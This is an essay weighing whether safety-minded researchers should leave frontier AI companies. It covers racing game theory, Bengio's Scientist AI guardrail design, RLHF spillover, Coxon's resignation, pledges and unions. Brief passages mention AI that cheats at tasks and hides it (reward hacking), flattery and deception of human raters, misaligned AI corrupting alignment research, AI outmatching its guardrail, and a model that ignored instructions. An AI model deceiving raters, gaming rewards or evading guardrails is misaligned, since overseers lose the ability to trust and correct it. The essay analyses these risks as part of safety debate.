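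Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes "burning a lead", in which a company slows down but stays ahead, from dropping out of the race. A company that burns its lead can gain only as much time as it was ahead by. And if every company races to build a lead it can burn later, none may end up with much of one.

Even a short lead could be valuable if AI did the safety research. Plan C, as Mowshowitz describes it, relies on makeshift safety methods working until AI can take over alignment research. If AI did this research ten times as fast as people, six months of its work would equal five years of theirs. But if that AI were subtly misaligned, the company might learn nothing it could trust in those six months. People who think alignment needs only patient work on known methods therefore see more value in a lead than people who think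 it needs new ideas.

The company must also use its lead for safety. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing and adjusting it before release, although it launched ChatGPT with an older model in the meantime. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Both companies gave up some sales to be cautious, but neither stopped work on its next model, a step Plan C would require.

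Companies will be more tempted to keep going near AGI, when being first is most valuable. A binding promise made in advance would help, but they have promised little. According to *Open Thread 424*, protesters in March 2026 asked the companies to commit to stopping AI research if every other company in the world agreed to do so. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had informally agreed in principle. Anthropic had expressed interest, but its new safety policy did not include an explicit commitment. Since the protesters' condition would be very hard to meet, agreeing to it would have required almost nothing of Anthropic for now. Alexander's plan is more demanding, because the careful companies would have to pause while others were still racing.

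### Whether rivals would slow down too

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how people who favour racing see the contest. In their view, two countries each get 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. A country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. The points show only how each country ranks the outcomes. Whatever one country does, the other does better by racing, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

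Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that in reality racing increases the risks of losing control of AI, of misuse and of preventive war, and that the winner shares these risks. They add that the winner may not gain complete dominance over the losers, and that a country can influence whether its rival races, through cooperation and perhaps deterrence. They concede that racing might make sense against an opponent who was certain to race, but find such certainty implausible. They also wrote in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way yet. Whatever governments are doing, Coxon's account of his colleagues' motives makes that hard to believe of the companies now.

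Carlsmith makes a similar point with an example in which the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. You have a reason to rush if the rival will, but if it won't, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, and you would probably rather wait. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, so each wants to hunt it if the other will. But Carlsmith notes that a developer who thinks the danger is imaginary will rush anyway.

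From his figures, we can also calculate how likely the rival must be to stop in response for stopping first to lower the risk of extinction. This assumes that the rival will certainly race if the careful developer does, but might stop if the careful developer stops. The table gives the threshold for different levels of safety in the careful developer, keeping the risk at 60% if the rival wins and 10% if both stop.

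| Risk if the careful developer wins | Needed chance, if the careful developer would win half the time | Needed chance, if it would certainly win |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 30% | 30% | 60% |
| 10% | 50% | 100% |

In the top row, the careful developer is only slightly safer than its rival, so even a small chance of a mutual pause justifies stopping. In the bottom row, the careful developer is as safe while racing as a mutual pause would be, which is roughly what Alexander believes about a very good Plan C. Stopping then makes sense only if the rival is more likely to stop too than the careful developer is to win the race. Much of the disagreement over SURA comes from people having different rows in mind.

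When one country has limited its own weapons, its rivals have sometimes followed, but not always. President Nixon ended America's biological weapons programme in 1969, but the Soviet Union continued its own. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, but the United States kept testing, and he resumed in February 1987. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw most of America's short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. But by then the Cold War was nearly over and the Soviet Union badly wanted to save money. These governments were also giving up weapons they already had or knew how to make, which is easier to judge than giving up something not yet invented.

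If the leading AI company stopped, the others would probably slow down somewhat even if they didn't want to, because once they caught up they would no longer have its example to follow. They might also feel less hurried with one fewer competitor. But they would gain the leader's customers and could buy more chips with the revenue. The net effect probably depends on how many other companies are close to the frontier. If three are within a month of the leader, they can keep learning from each other and would still feel pressure to hurry.

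The same reasoning applies, on a much smaller scale, to one employee's resignation. Suppose the careful company now has an even chance of winning, a mutual pause is very unlikely, and the resignation lowers the company's chance of winning by one percentage point. With the figures in the top row, the resignation reduces the risk of extinction if it raises the chance of a mutual pause by more than about 0.2 points. With the figures in the bottom row, it has to raise that chance by more than two points. This calculation leaves out any change in how the remaining staff would act with one fewer worried colleague.

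## Where do the people who leave go, and what do they build?

Some researchers who left an AI company because they distrusted it went on to start another. Such a departure can bring AGI closer, because the researchers keep working in the field and their new company may attract money and computers that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

Suppose that AGI is 36 months away, that a 1% increase in research labour speeds progress by 0.33%, and that a 1% increase in computing power speeds it by 0.67%. If 5% of researchers leave the field for good, AGI arrives about 0.6 months later. If they instead start a company whose investors add 20% to the field's computing power, AGI arrives about four months earlier. The speedup would be smaller if those investors would otherwise have backed an existing AI company, or if the new company mostly repeated its rivals' experiments.

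### Companies founded as safer alternatives

After buying DeepMind in 2014, Google employed many of the best AI researchers. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman and Musk announced OpenAI that December as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges, and Ilya Sutskever left Google to lead its research.

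OpenAI became a counterweight to Google, but it also made Google hurry. Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, by 2021 but had not released it to the public. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red", and within five months the company had launched a chatbot and begun merging its two main AI laboratories. AGI would probably be further off if OpenAI had never existed, though Google's researchers had invented the transformer and would have kept improving on it.

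Dario Amodei, who had led OpenAI's research, left with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. He has said that they believed larger models would keep getting more powerful and that safety needed more attention than it was getting. In a 2024 interview, he said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive and that it's better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. Jaan Tallinn, a prominent donor to AI safety, led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million.

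Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said that having only one product, a safe superintelligence, would protect the company from short-term commercial pressure. They also planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. The company had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling anything. Its effect on the pace of the field is hard to judge because it has kept its methods secret. In November 2025 Sutskever said he had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually, which would make his company more like its rivals.

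According to Alberto, OpenAI was founded to stop DeepMind from winning, Anthropic to stop OpenAI, and xAI to stop Anthropic. The last claim seems wrong, since Musk founded xAI in 2023 mainly in response to Google and OpenAI, whose board he had left. He founded it in the same month that he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

### Two readings of Anthropic

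Anthropic's defenders think it raised safety standards across the industry. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a good practice and its rivals copy it to avoid looking worse. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied its safeguards to the dangerous abilities its models showed in tests. OpenAI published a similar framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But Anthropic deserves only part of the credit, because it developed the idea with the evaluators who later became METR. The policies are also voluntary, and each company can rewrite its own.

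Anthropic's critics think it intensified the race. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. But Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that word of an Anthropic chatbot had spread within OpenAI before OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT. If that is right, Claude helped speed up the race before the public could use it. Anthropic later told investors that it would build a model ten times more capable than the best then available. It has since sold shares to the public, so it now has many more shareholders to satisfy. According to CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers*, it was the first AI laboratory to go public.

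Whether founding Anthropic was a good choice depends partly on what its founders would otherwise have done. Several of them had helped build GPT-3, so if they had stayed, OpenAI would probably have moved faster and had less competition. If they had left AI research, the field would have had neither their skills nor the money they raised. Founding Anthropic therefore looks much better compared with staying at OpenAI than compared with quitting the field.

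Anthropic probably both sped up AI development and reduced its risks. The evidence that it sped things up seems stronger, because its models plainly put pressure on OpenAI and Google, while nobody can point to a disaster that its policies prevented. But a prevented disaster would be hard to identify, so this comparison is somewhat unfair.

### Bengio's letter

Yoshua Bengio wants people who leave to do something else. His letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published by the newsletter Transformer on 8 October 2026, addresses the researchers he trained and those who learned from his work. He admits that he played down warnings about AI for years because he wanted to keep doing research he loved. ChatGPT led him to change his mind, and he now suspects that his readers may be reasoning as he once did.

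Bengio says he isn't judging those who stay, and he grants that they have real reasons, above all access to far more information and resources than outsiders have. But he thinks the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also doubts that governments will regulate in time. Two weeks earlier, he had told the UN Security Council that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solutions.

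Bengio rejects the claims that America must beat China and that one particular company must beat the rest, because he thinks none of these countries or companies is prepared to build AI safely. This is a good reply to someone who stays to help a favoured company win, but a weaker one to a safety researcher who expects the company to build AGI anyway and hopes to prevent some of the damage. That researcher might agree with Bengio about the race and still think the job worth doing.

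Bengio invites people who leave to join LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal in 2025, or similar organizations, which he says lack time and "people like you". He has an interest in recruiting them, but his invitation is a response to the common worry that safety researchers who quit would have nothing useful to do outside the frontier companies. How good a response it is depends on whether LawZero's main project, Scientist AI, can work.

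### How Scientist AI would work

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Scientist AI as an alternative to AI agents. It argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have very limited ways to act and no goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the current design.

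The first step is to prepare the training data. Ordinary language models learn to continue text as people would, so they may also learn to imitate people's aims and falsehoods. Scientist AI's data would instead record who said what. For example, *AI Safety* (2026) explains that if a company says its product is safe, the data would record that the company said so and leave open whether it is true. Only things like direct measurements, completed computations and proofs would count as observed facts.

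The second step is to train a Predictor, a neural network that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. It tries to match the answer that Bayes' rule would give, starting from initial probabilities and revising them in light of the data. Suppose that 60% of such products are safe, and that companies call 95% of the safe ones and 80% of the unsafe ones safe. Once a company has called its product safe, the probability that it is safe is

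(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 64%.

The company's assurance barely changes the estimate, because a company with an unsafe product would probably have said the same thing. For harder questions, a component called the Explainer proposes statements that might account for the evidence. The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true and averages over them. People can inspect the statements to see how the Predictor reached its answer.

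Training must also not reward the Predictor for influencing events. If developers rewarded a system whenever a bank failed as it had predicted, the system could earn reward by publishing forecasts so alarming that customers withdrew their money. Scientist AI's developers would train it on a fixed set of data and would never select a version based on the effects of its released predictions. It could still predict the effects of its own forecasts, but training would not favour one effect over another.

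The last step is to decide whether to release an answer or allow an action. If an AI agent proposes to install a software patch, for instance, the Predictor estimates the probability of specified harms with and without the patch. The 2026 design compares the two probabilities by their log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If the patch raises the risk of an outage from 0.1% to 1%, the log-odds rise by about 2.3, so a system with a threshold of 2 would block it.

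Bengio and colleagues also argue mathematically that training would rarely produce a dangerous Predictor. To help with a complicated harmful plan, a Predictor would have to underestimate the danger consistently across many questions. Let *R* be the largest share of possible Predictors that would do this at any level of training error, and let *C* be the most by which training could multiply that share. The probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is then at most *C* × *R*. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, that probability would be at most one in a million.

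These numbers are illustrative, and the argument is only as strong as the reasons for thinking that *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues give plausible reasons, but measuring either number in a real system would be very hard. They don't cover errors caused by too little data, deliberate misuse, or the safety of agents that use the Predictor. They specify what the data-preparation step must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it.

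### Could Scientist AI catch up?

LawZero is growing but is still small. It started with $30 million from donors, according to Fortune (2025), and a technical team of over 15 researchers, according to its launch announcement. Nvidia donated computing resources in July 2026. In September, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars (a little over US$200 million), which LawZero will spend partly on its own computing infrastructure and a Berlin office. OpenAI's staff received about that much in stock every two weeks in 2025. Bengio says he has a plan to secure billions more. Without that money, LawZero probably can't match the frontier companies unless its method needs far less computing.

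It may not need to match them to be useful. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, an outside assessment from 2025, suggests that Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail for any agent, however its developers built it. The short-term plan in the 2025 proposal was to build such a guardrail by adapting an existing frontier model, which would cost much less than training one from scratch. Bengio told CBS News that LawZero has since shifted toward shorter-term goals. It now wants to show that a different way of training can avoid reward hacking, in which an AI cheats at its task and tries to hide the cheating.

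However, the 2025 proposal requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, because a more capable AI might find a way around it. If LawZero built its guardrail from an open-weight model, it would start several months behind the best closed models. A frontier company could solve this by letting LawZero adapt the company's newest model, but LawZero would then depend on the companies that Bengio is urging people to leave.

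Scientist AI could also add to AI capabilities, because a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answers and reporting back what happened. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands", and that LawZero's board will help decide whom to work with and how to share the results. Keeping the method secret would also prevent careful companies from using it.

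### Moving people from capabilities to safety

Differential technological development, which Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002, means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones so that the protection arrives first. A researcher who moves from capabilities to safety seems to help both by slowing the dangerous work and by speeding up the protective work, while one who leaves for unrelated work helps only in the first way.

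Suppose that 1,000 people work on capabilities and 100 on safety in the earlier race between AGI and a reliable way to make it safe, which began at even odds. Assume also that the rate of progress in each field is proportional to the number of people working in it. If 50 capabilities researchers leave AI research, the chance that the safety method comes first rises from 50% to 51.3%. If they move to safety research instead, it rises to 61.2%, because they increase the number of safety researchers by half. The gain would be smaller if they were worse at safety research or duplicated each other's work.

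Remmelt Ellen argues in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* that safety research also speeds up capabilities, because tools for inspecting and aligning models help companies build more useful products. He adds that visible safety work helps companies recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, and that managers can reassign safety staff to other projects. 80,000 Hours disagreed, replying that working at these companies can be the best next step for some people, even in roles outside safety.

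In the example, this spillover only slightly changes the chance that the safe method comes first. If each safety researcher also speeds up AGI as much as a capabilities researcher does, moving 50 people to safety doesn't change when AGI arrives, and the safe method still has a 60% chance of coming first. If each safety researcher speeds up AGI twice as much as a capabilities researcher, the move makes progress toward AGI about 4% faster, and the chance is 59%.

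The move backfires only if the safety work does little to make AI safe. If the extra researchers contributed nothing to the safe method and each sped up AGI twice as much as a capabilities researcher, the chance would fall to 49%. Ellen believes something like this, since he thinks safety researchers can't keep up with the growing complexity of the systems they are trying to control. So the protection a safety job provides usually matters more than its effect on capabilities.

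Some people in online discussions say that such estimates leave out the largest spillover, the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic by people worried about AI. Others reply that worried researchers had so much influence then because hardly anyone else took AGI seriously. On that view, someone who takes up safety research now will speed up AGI much less than those researchers did. This seems right for an ordinary researcher, but not for one who might found a company.

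### Training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the clearest case in the dispute over spillover. In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. People compared pairs of short video clips about 900 times, and training rewarded the behaviour they preferred. The researchers wanted a way to teach AI goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down.

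OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. It then used the method in ChatGPT, whose success brought a lot of money and competition into the field. If the method was essential to that success, a few safety researchers did more to speed up AI than most capabilities researchers.

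Christiano defended the work in a 2023 essay as a simple first step toward harder problems, such as supervising AI on tasks that people can't judge by themselves. He also thought it had a modest effect on the pace of AI, and that avoiding it would have left an overhang, because companies could quickly have made their models more useful later. This is plausible, since companies can also make a fairly good chatbot by training a model on human-written answers. The method may have brought the boom forward by months, but probably not by many years.

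Bengio would also question whether training models with human feedback counts as safety research. He and his colleagues argue that the method rewards answers for their effect on the people judging them, which encourages a model to influence people instead of being honest. Flattery is one result. However, companies have also used human feedback to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. The method has probably made today's chatbots safer to use, but it offers much less protection against an AI that can deceive the people who rate it.

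### Auditors, advocates and officials

Others who left work on testing, auditing and forecasting rather than building AI or designing safeguards for it. Beth Barnes left OpenAI and founded METR, which tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks. Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, founded a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of frontier companies. Daniel Kokotajlo started the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of how AI might develop.

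These jobs take people out of capabilities research without adding a competitor, although auditing may also help that research somewhat. One critic thinks METR speeds up AI more than Barnes realises. A good test can show developers where their models are weak, and a rising score can attract investors. But the companies already run many tests of their own, so METR probably does much more to inform governments and the public than to speed up AI.

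Some people who leave join governments. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, went to Britain's AI Security Institute, and Christiano became head of AI safety at its American counterpart in 2024. Officials may gain powers that no employee or auditor has, but can lose them when the government changes. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety".

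Researchers who leave to become auditors or officials also lose touch with how the companies work. A year after leaving, they may know little about how the newest models are trained, so an auditor's usefulness increasingly depends on what the companies agree to show.

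## Can leaving slow AI by moving the public, governments and colleagues?

A researcher who resigns in public removes labour from the field and also sends a message, which may matter far more. On the earlier figures, one average researcher among 5,000 delays AGI by about 53 minutes by leaving for good. If the resignation also raised the chance of a one-year worldwide pause by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected delay would grow by nearly nine hours. Even for someone who did the work of 50 people and whom nobody could replace, the message would cause more delay than the lost labour if it raised that chance by more than 1.5 percentage points. Nobody knows how to measure such small changes, though, and a badly judged resignation could lower the chance by making worried researchers look like cranks.

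### Why people might believe someone who resigns

AI employees who call their own products dangerous face considerable suspicion. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports critics' claims that Anthropic and OpenAI are hyping their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them. Employees can't rebut this charge with a warning that requires no sacrifice, because someone with those motives would give the same warning.

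Economists call an action a costly signal if it is hard enough that people would rarely take it unless they meant what it implies. Michael Spence's 1973 example was education. If less able people find a degree much harder to earn, employers can learn something about ability from it even if the courses taught nothing useful. Coxon's resignation two months before his Anthropic shares vested is a similar signal. He told Axios that he had nothing left to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", and someone only talking up the share price would have stayed to collect the shares.

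Suppose half of the employees who warn about AI are sincere, and that in a given year 2% of the sincere ones and 0.1% of the others resign and give up their shares. Someone who resigns this way then has about a 95% chance of being sincere. Resigning this way can therefore be strong evidence of sincerity even if very few people do it, as long as sincere people do it much more often than the others.

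The signal was imperfect because Coxon still held shares in OpenAI, a rival that might gain from Anthropic's embarrassment. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in his newsletter in November that Coxon had pledged to donate his equity, which should remove most of that doubt. But giving up money shows only that a person believes something, not that it is true. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, accepts that Coxon was sincere but considers human extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. He thinks many people at frontier companies, especially Anthropic, have lost touch with how outsiders see AI.

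In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to a worsening organisation by leaving (exit) or by complaining and trying to change it (voice). He worried that easy exit weakens voice because the people who care most leave first. Nigeria's railways, for example, stayed bad partly because their most demanding customers had switched to lorries. But managers also have less reason to listen to complaints from people who will never leave. A public resignation combines exit and voice, but the person who resigns can no longer object from inside.

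### What followed Coxon's resignation

Coxon's post had over 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's similar post when he left OpenAI in 2024, and about one million for Mrinank Sharma's in February 2026. Financial sacrifice can't explain the difference. Daniel Kokotajlo also gave up equity when he left OpenAI, in his case to be free to criticise the company (Transformer, *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*), but he drew a far smaller audience than Coxon.

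Colleagues still in their jobs quickly backed him, including Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks of Anthropic. Joe Benton, who was then still at Anthropic, called the account "broadly accurate". According to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Irish Times, Julie Steele of OpenAI said AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. Six people at the companies told The New York Times that some staff were urging top executives to pause.

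Politicians responded within two days. International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* quotes Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, who had read the whole thread and found it "highly concerning", and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, who said Americans wanted a pause. Nate Soares, who has warned of extinction from AI for years, used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. According to the newsletter thezvi, when he met one member of Congress that autumn, about six came through the room asking how much time was left. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that the New York City Council had called Coxon to testify on 5 October alongside representatives of AI companies.

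That week OpenAI's chief, Sam Altman, also told staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On 12 September Anthropic's chief, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower improvement in AI models. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the idea.

Opinion polls from that autumn look favourable to a slowdown. In an AP-NORC poll reported in The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026), 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. David Shor, a Democratic pollster whom thezvi quotes, found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. But it still ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues, about level with crime, and politicians can safely ignore a majority view if few people vote on it.

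### How much of this the resignation caused

Much of the concern already existed in July, when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. Employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind then met, and many agreed that the companies were building AI too fast. Later that month staff published the letter "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,224 signatures by the time the companies endorsed it, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories, including Amodei, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to 24 Chasa's *Над 1000 AI експерти предупреждават за опасността от неконтролирано развитие*, Altman had said a day before the letter that leading companies might have to slow down deliberately, so his offer in September was consistent with his earlier view.

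Amodei's essay went further than the letter, because it asked companies to slow down now. The resignation may have helped move the chiefs from the letter's position to the essay's. But the summer's hacks would have pushed them the same way. Coxon himself wrote in his thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates into Turkish, that warning shots such as the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies more feasible.

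It is also doubtful how much the resignation contributed to the response in Congress. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) claims that the post brought Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune together on a bill that would let regulators demand safety tests and block catastrophically dangerous models. That article appeared four days after the post, and senators rarely negotiate a bill from scratch that quickly. Both Cruz and Sanders had already been working on AI legislation. Representative Greg Casar, who introduced a bill with Sanders to suspend AI development until a federal regulator exists, had taken his view of the danger from Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. When a Senate subcommittee later held a hearing on rogue AI, the senators came prepared with details of the Hugging Face hack. The resignation probably made politicians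 act sooner and speak more openly, but had less influence on what they proposed.

It is more likely to have caused the sudden public attention, though other factors contributed. Lambert thinks the incidents and breakthroughs of 2026 had made people more receptive than they were to earlier warnings. Lichtenberg points out that Americans had turned against data centres in February and March because of worries such as rising electricity prices. Coxon had also arranged an exclusive story with *The Wall Street Journal* before posting, and Lambert suspects that he alerted advocacy groups as well. Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast came out the same day.

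The sociologist Mark Granovetter described in 1978 how one person can have such a large effect in a group that is ready for it. Suppose 100 employees share a worry, and each will say so in public once enough others have. The first needs nobody else, the second needs one other, the third needs two, and so on up to the last, who needs 99. All 100 end up speaking. If only the second person were different, needing two others instead of one, the first would speak and nobody would follow. The two groups would look almost identical in a survey, so the silence after earlier resignations was not good evidence that the next would fail, and Coxon's success is not good evidence that another would do as well.

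Lichtenberg warns that people in such a cascade may copy one another, in which case the number who agree is weak evidence that they are right. This seems less true of the AI companies' staff than of the public. One Anthropic employee wrote of Coxon's comments in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying", which suggests that colleagues were revealing a view they already held.

Someone else might have set off the same response. Robert O'Callahan left Google later that month for similar reasons, and he says the date had nothing to do with Coxon's exit. So even if Coxon had stayed, the public would have heard a similar complaint from a departing employee within about three weeks. O'Callahan did not work on AI models, so he might not have won the same support from well-known safety researchers. Still, Coxon's effect may partly have been to bring a public reaction forward by a few weeks or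 months.

### Releases and pauses

President Trump did not change course. He called anxieties about AI a "hoax" and opposed regulation, saying it would put the United States at a disadvantage against China. At the end of September he hosted technology executives who signed an agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. He described the agreement as morally binding, but it did not require anyone to slow down.

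The companies kept improving their models as well. By the end of November, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and gone public, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The resignation may still have had some effect, but these releases show that a chief executive can call for a slower pace and keep selling better models, especially if he thinks everyone should slow down together. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Amodei followed his essay with a second one listing five things that AI legislation should include, and OpenAI proposed a measure of its models' progress that might help to pace that progress. Steps like these could make a later slowdown easier without causing one now.

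The pauses companies made in 2026 followed safety incidents or failed tests. PBS reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some evaluations after the summer's hacks while they added safeguards. In August OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks and resumed under tighter controls, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Both pauses came before Coxon resigned. At the end of September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was unreliable and often ignored instructions, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Public pressure may have made that decision easier, but OpenAI released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the same week.

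If the two-week stop in August delayed AGI by even one day, it delayed it as much as 27 average researchers would by leaving for good. A resignation can contribute to such a pause by making executives more afraid of the next incident, but it seems much less effective than an actual incident.

### Pledges that depend on others

Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in July that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" (quoted by Shivam in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*). Researchers could get around this with a conditional pledge, in which each signer promises to stop work only if enough others promise the same. Crowdfunding sites use the same idea when they charge backers only if a project reaches its goal. Until enough people sign, nobody has to give up a job, so companies keep the staff who are worried about AI.

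Such a pledge addresses much of the worry that companies would simply replace researchers who leave. A company that loses one researcher can hire from a rival or promote the next-best candidate. If half of the few hundred people who can lead a large training run stop at once, the rivals are short of people too. Each departure also causes more delay when many people leave together. If AGI is 36 months away and the speed of progress varies with the square root of research labour, losing 1% of researchers without replacement delays AGI by about 0.18 months, while losing 50% delays it by 14.9 months, about 65% more than fifty times the smaller delay.

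A conditional pledge to leave needs a separate threshold for each company. If a pledge takes effect at 500 signatures and 400 of them come from Anthropic, that company loses most of its worried people and another takes the lead. Requiring signatures from, say, a third of the researchers at each of the four leading companies avoids this, but it is much harder to achieve because too few signatures at the least worried company would block the pledge.

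Signing a pledge to stop AI research is easier than keeping it. The Free State Project asked libertarians to promise to move to New Hampshire once 20,000 people had signed. It reached that number in 2016, but only about 6,000 had moved by 2022. AI researchers would be more tempted to break their promise, because companies would offer a lot of money to anyone who stayed after the others left. A researcher could even sign while planning to stay and take the money. The pledge would probably need a trusted outsider to keep the names secret until it took effect, and some way to publicly embarrass signers who kept working.

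The promise that protesters asked companies to make in March 2026 was also conditional, but it depended on every other laboratory pausing. That would include all the Chinese companies, whose agreement SFist's *A 'Stop the AI Race' Rally and Protest Planned Saturday* (2026) calls seemingly impossible. Agreement might be easier if fewer companies had to pause. According to the protesters, Amodei had said at Davos that he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only ones in the race. But if only two companies paused, the rest could catch up, so the promise would have to require a pause by nearly all the companies near the frontier.

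### A union for AI researchers

Scott Alexander, who opposes quitting before rivals stop, proposed in a November 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten that worried staff organise instead. He doesn't call for a conventional union with a ballot and formal recognition. American labour law already protects "concerted activity", which he describes as two or more workers doing anything that resembles labour activism. A company may not fire people for belonging to such a group, planning demands together or striking over working conditions.

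He thinks many safety demands also concern working conditions, such as whistleblower protection, audit rules and the staffing of safety teams. He suggests starting with demands about AI that does AI research, because such AI threatens researchers' own jobs and the demands might attract colleagues who don't worry about extinction. He concedes that the end of the world probably doesn't count as a working condition, because what matters legally is harm to the workplace beyond the harm to everyone else. Staff could still strike over it, but the company would then be free to fire them.

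Alexander thinks this hardly matters, because good AI researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each and are nearly irreplaceable. If a dozen of the best threaten to walk out, he argues, the company will want to negotiate regardless of the law. This seems right for the few who can run the largest projects. But they may need that leverage more than he suggests, because American labour law doesn't protect supervisors or managers, and many of the most valuable researchers lead teams. The law does protect ordinary staff, but the company can replace them more easily.

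Strikes have force because the researchers are hard to replace, so permanent resignations would slow a company down too. But a company gains nothing by giving in to researchers who have already left, whereas strikers offer to come back if it agrees to an audit.

Alexander suggests that staff could make deals that their employers can't. Executives fear that agreeing with competitors to slow down would break antitrust law, but unions get less scrutiny. In his hypothetical example, OpenAI's managers want to build a "looped transformer", a design that could do more of its reasoning internally, where people can't read it, and they say that Anthropic will build one if OpenAI doesn't. OpenAI's staff ask Anthropic's staff whether they would strike if Anthropic tried to build one. If the answer is yes, both groups can refuse to work on it without putting their own company behind the other.

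Alexander admits that Meta or DeepSeek could still build it, but he thinks the deal could become an industry standard or a starting point for governments. He also admits that this example may be borderline legal, particularly if the two chief executives had quietly encouraged it. American courts have exempted unions from antitrust law provided they act in their own interest and don't combine with employers. A deal about model design that the employers secretly wanted would fit that exemption poorly. Alexander would welcome a lawsuit for the publicity, and he expects AGI to arrive before it is resolved.

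Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Coxon resigned. It aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments", and she asked people who stay in their jobs to think about how to use their leverage. According to Alexander, the coalition supports interested employees and is looking into other ways of organising. He thinks employees should act quickly, because AI could start to make them obsolete as soon as 2027, and striking gives workers no leverage if AI can do their jobs.

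### The threat to move to Microsoft

A collective threat to quit can work. In November 2023, about 95% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter that got Sam Altman reinstated. The board could not have run the company without them or hired 700 replacements in a week.

The signers also risked little of their pay or their careers by threatening to leave, because the letter said that Microsoft had promised everyone a job. Many had a financial reason to sign, since a planned sale of employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion depended on the company surviving. A strike for safety would require people to give up money rather than protect it, so it would be unlikely to get 95% support.

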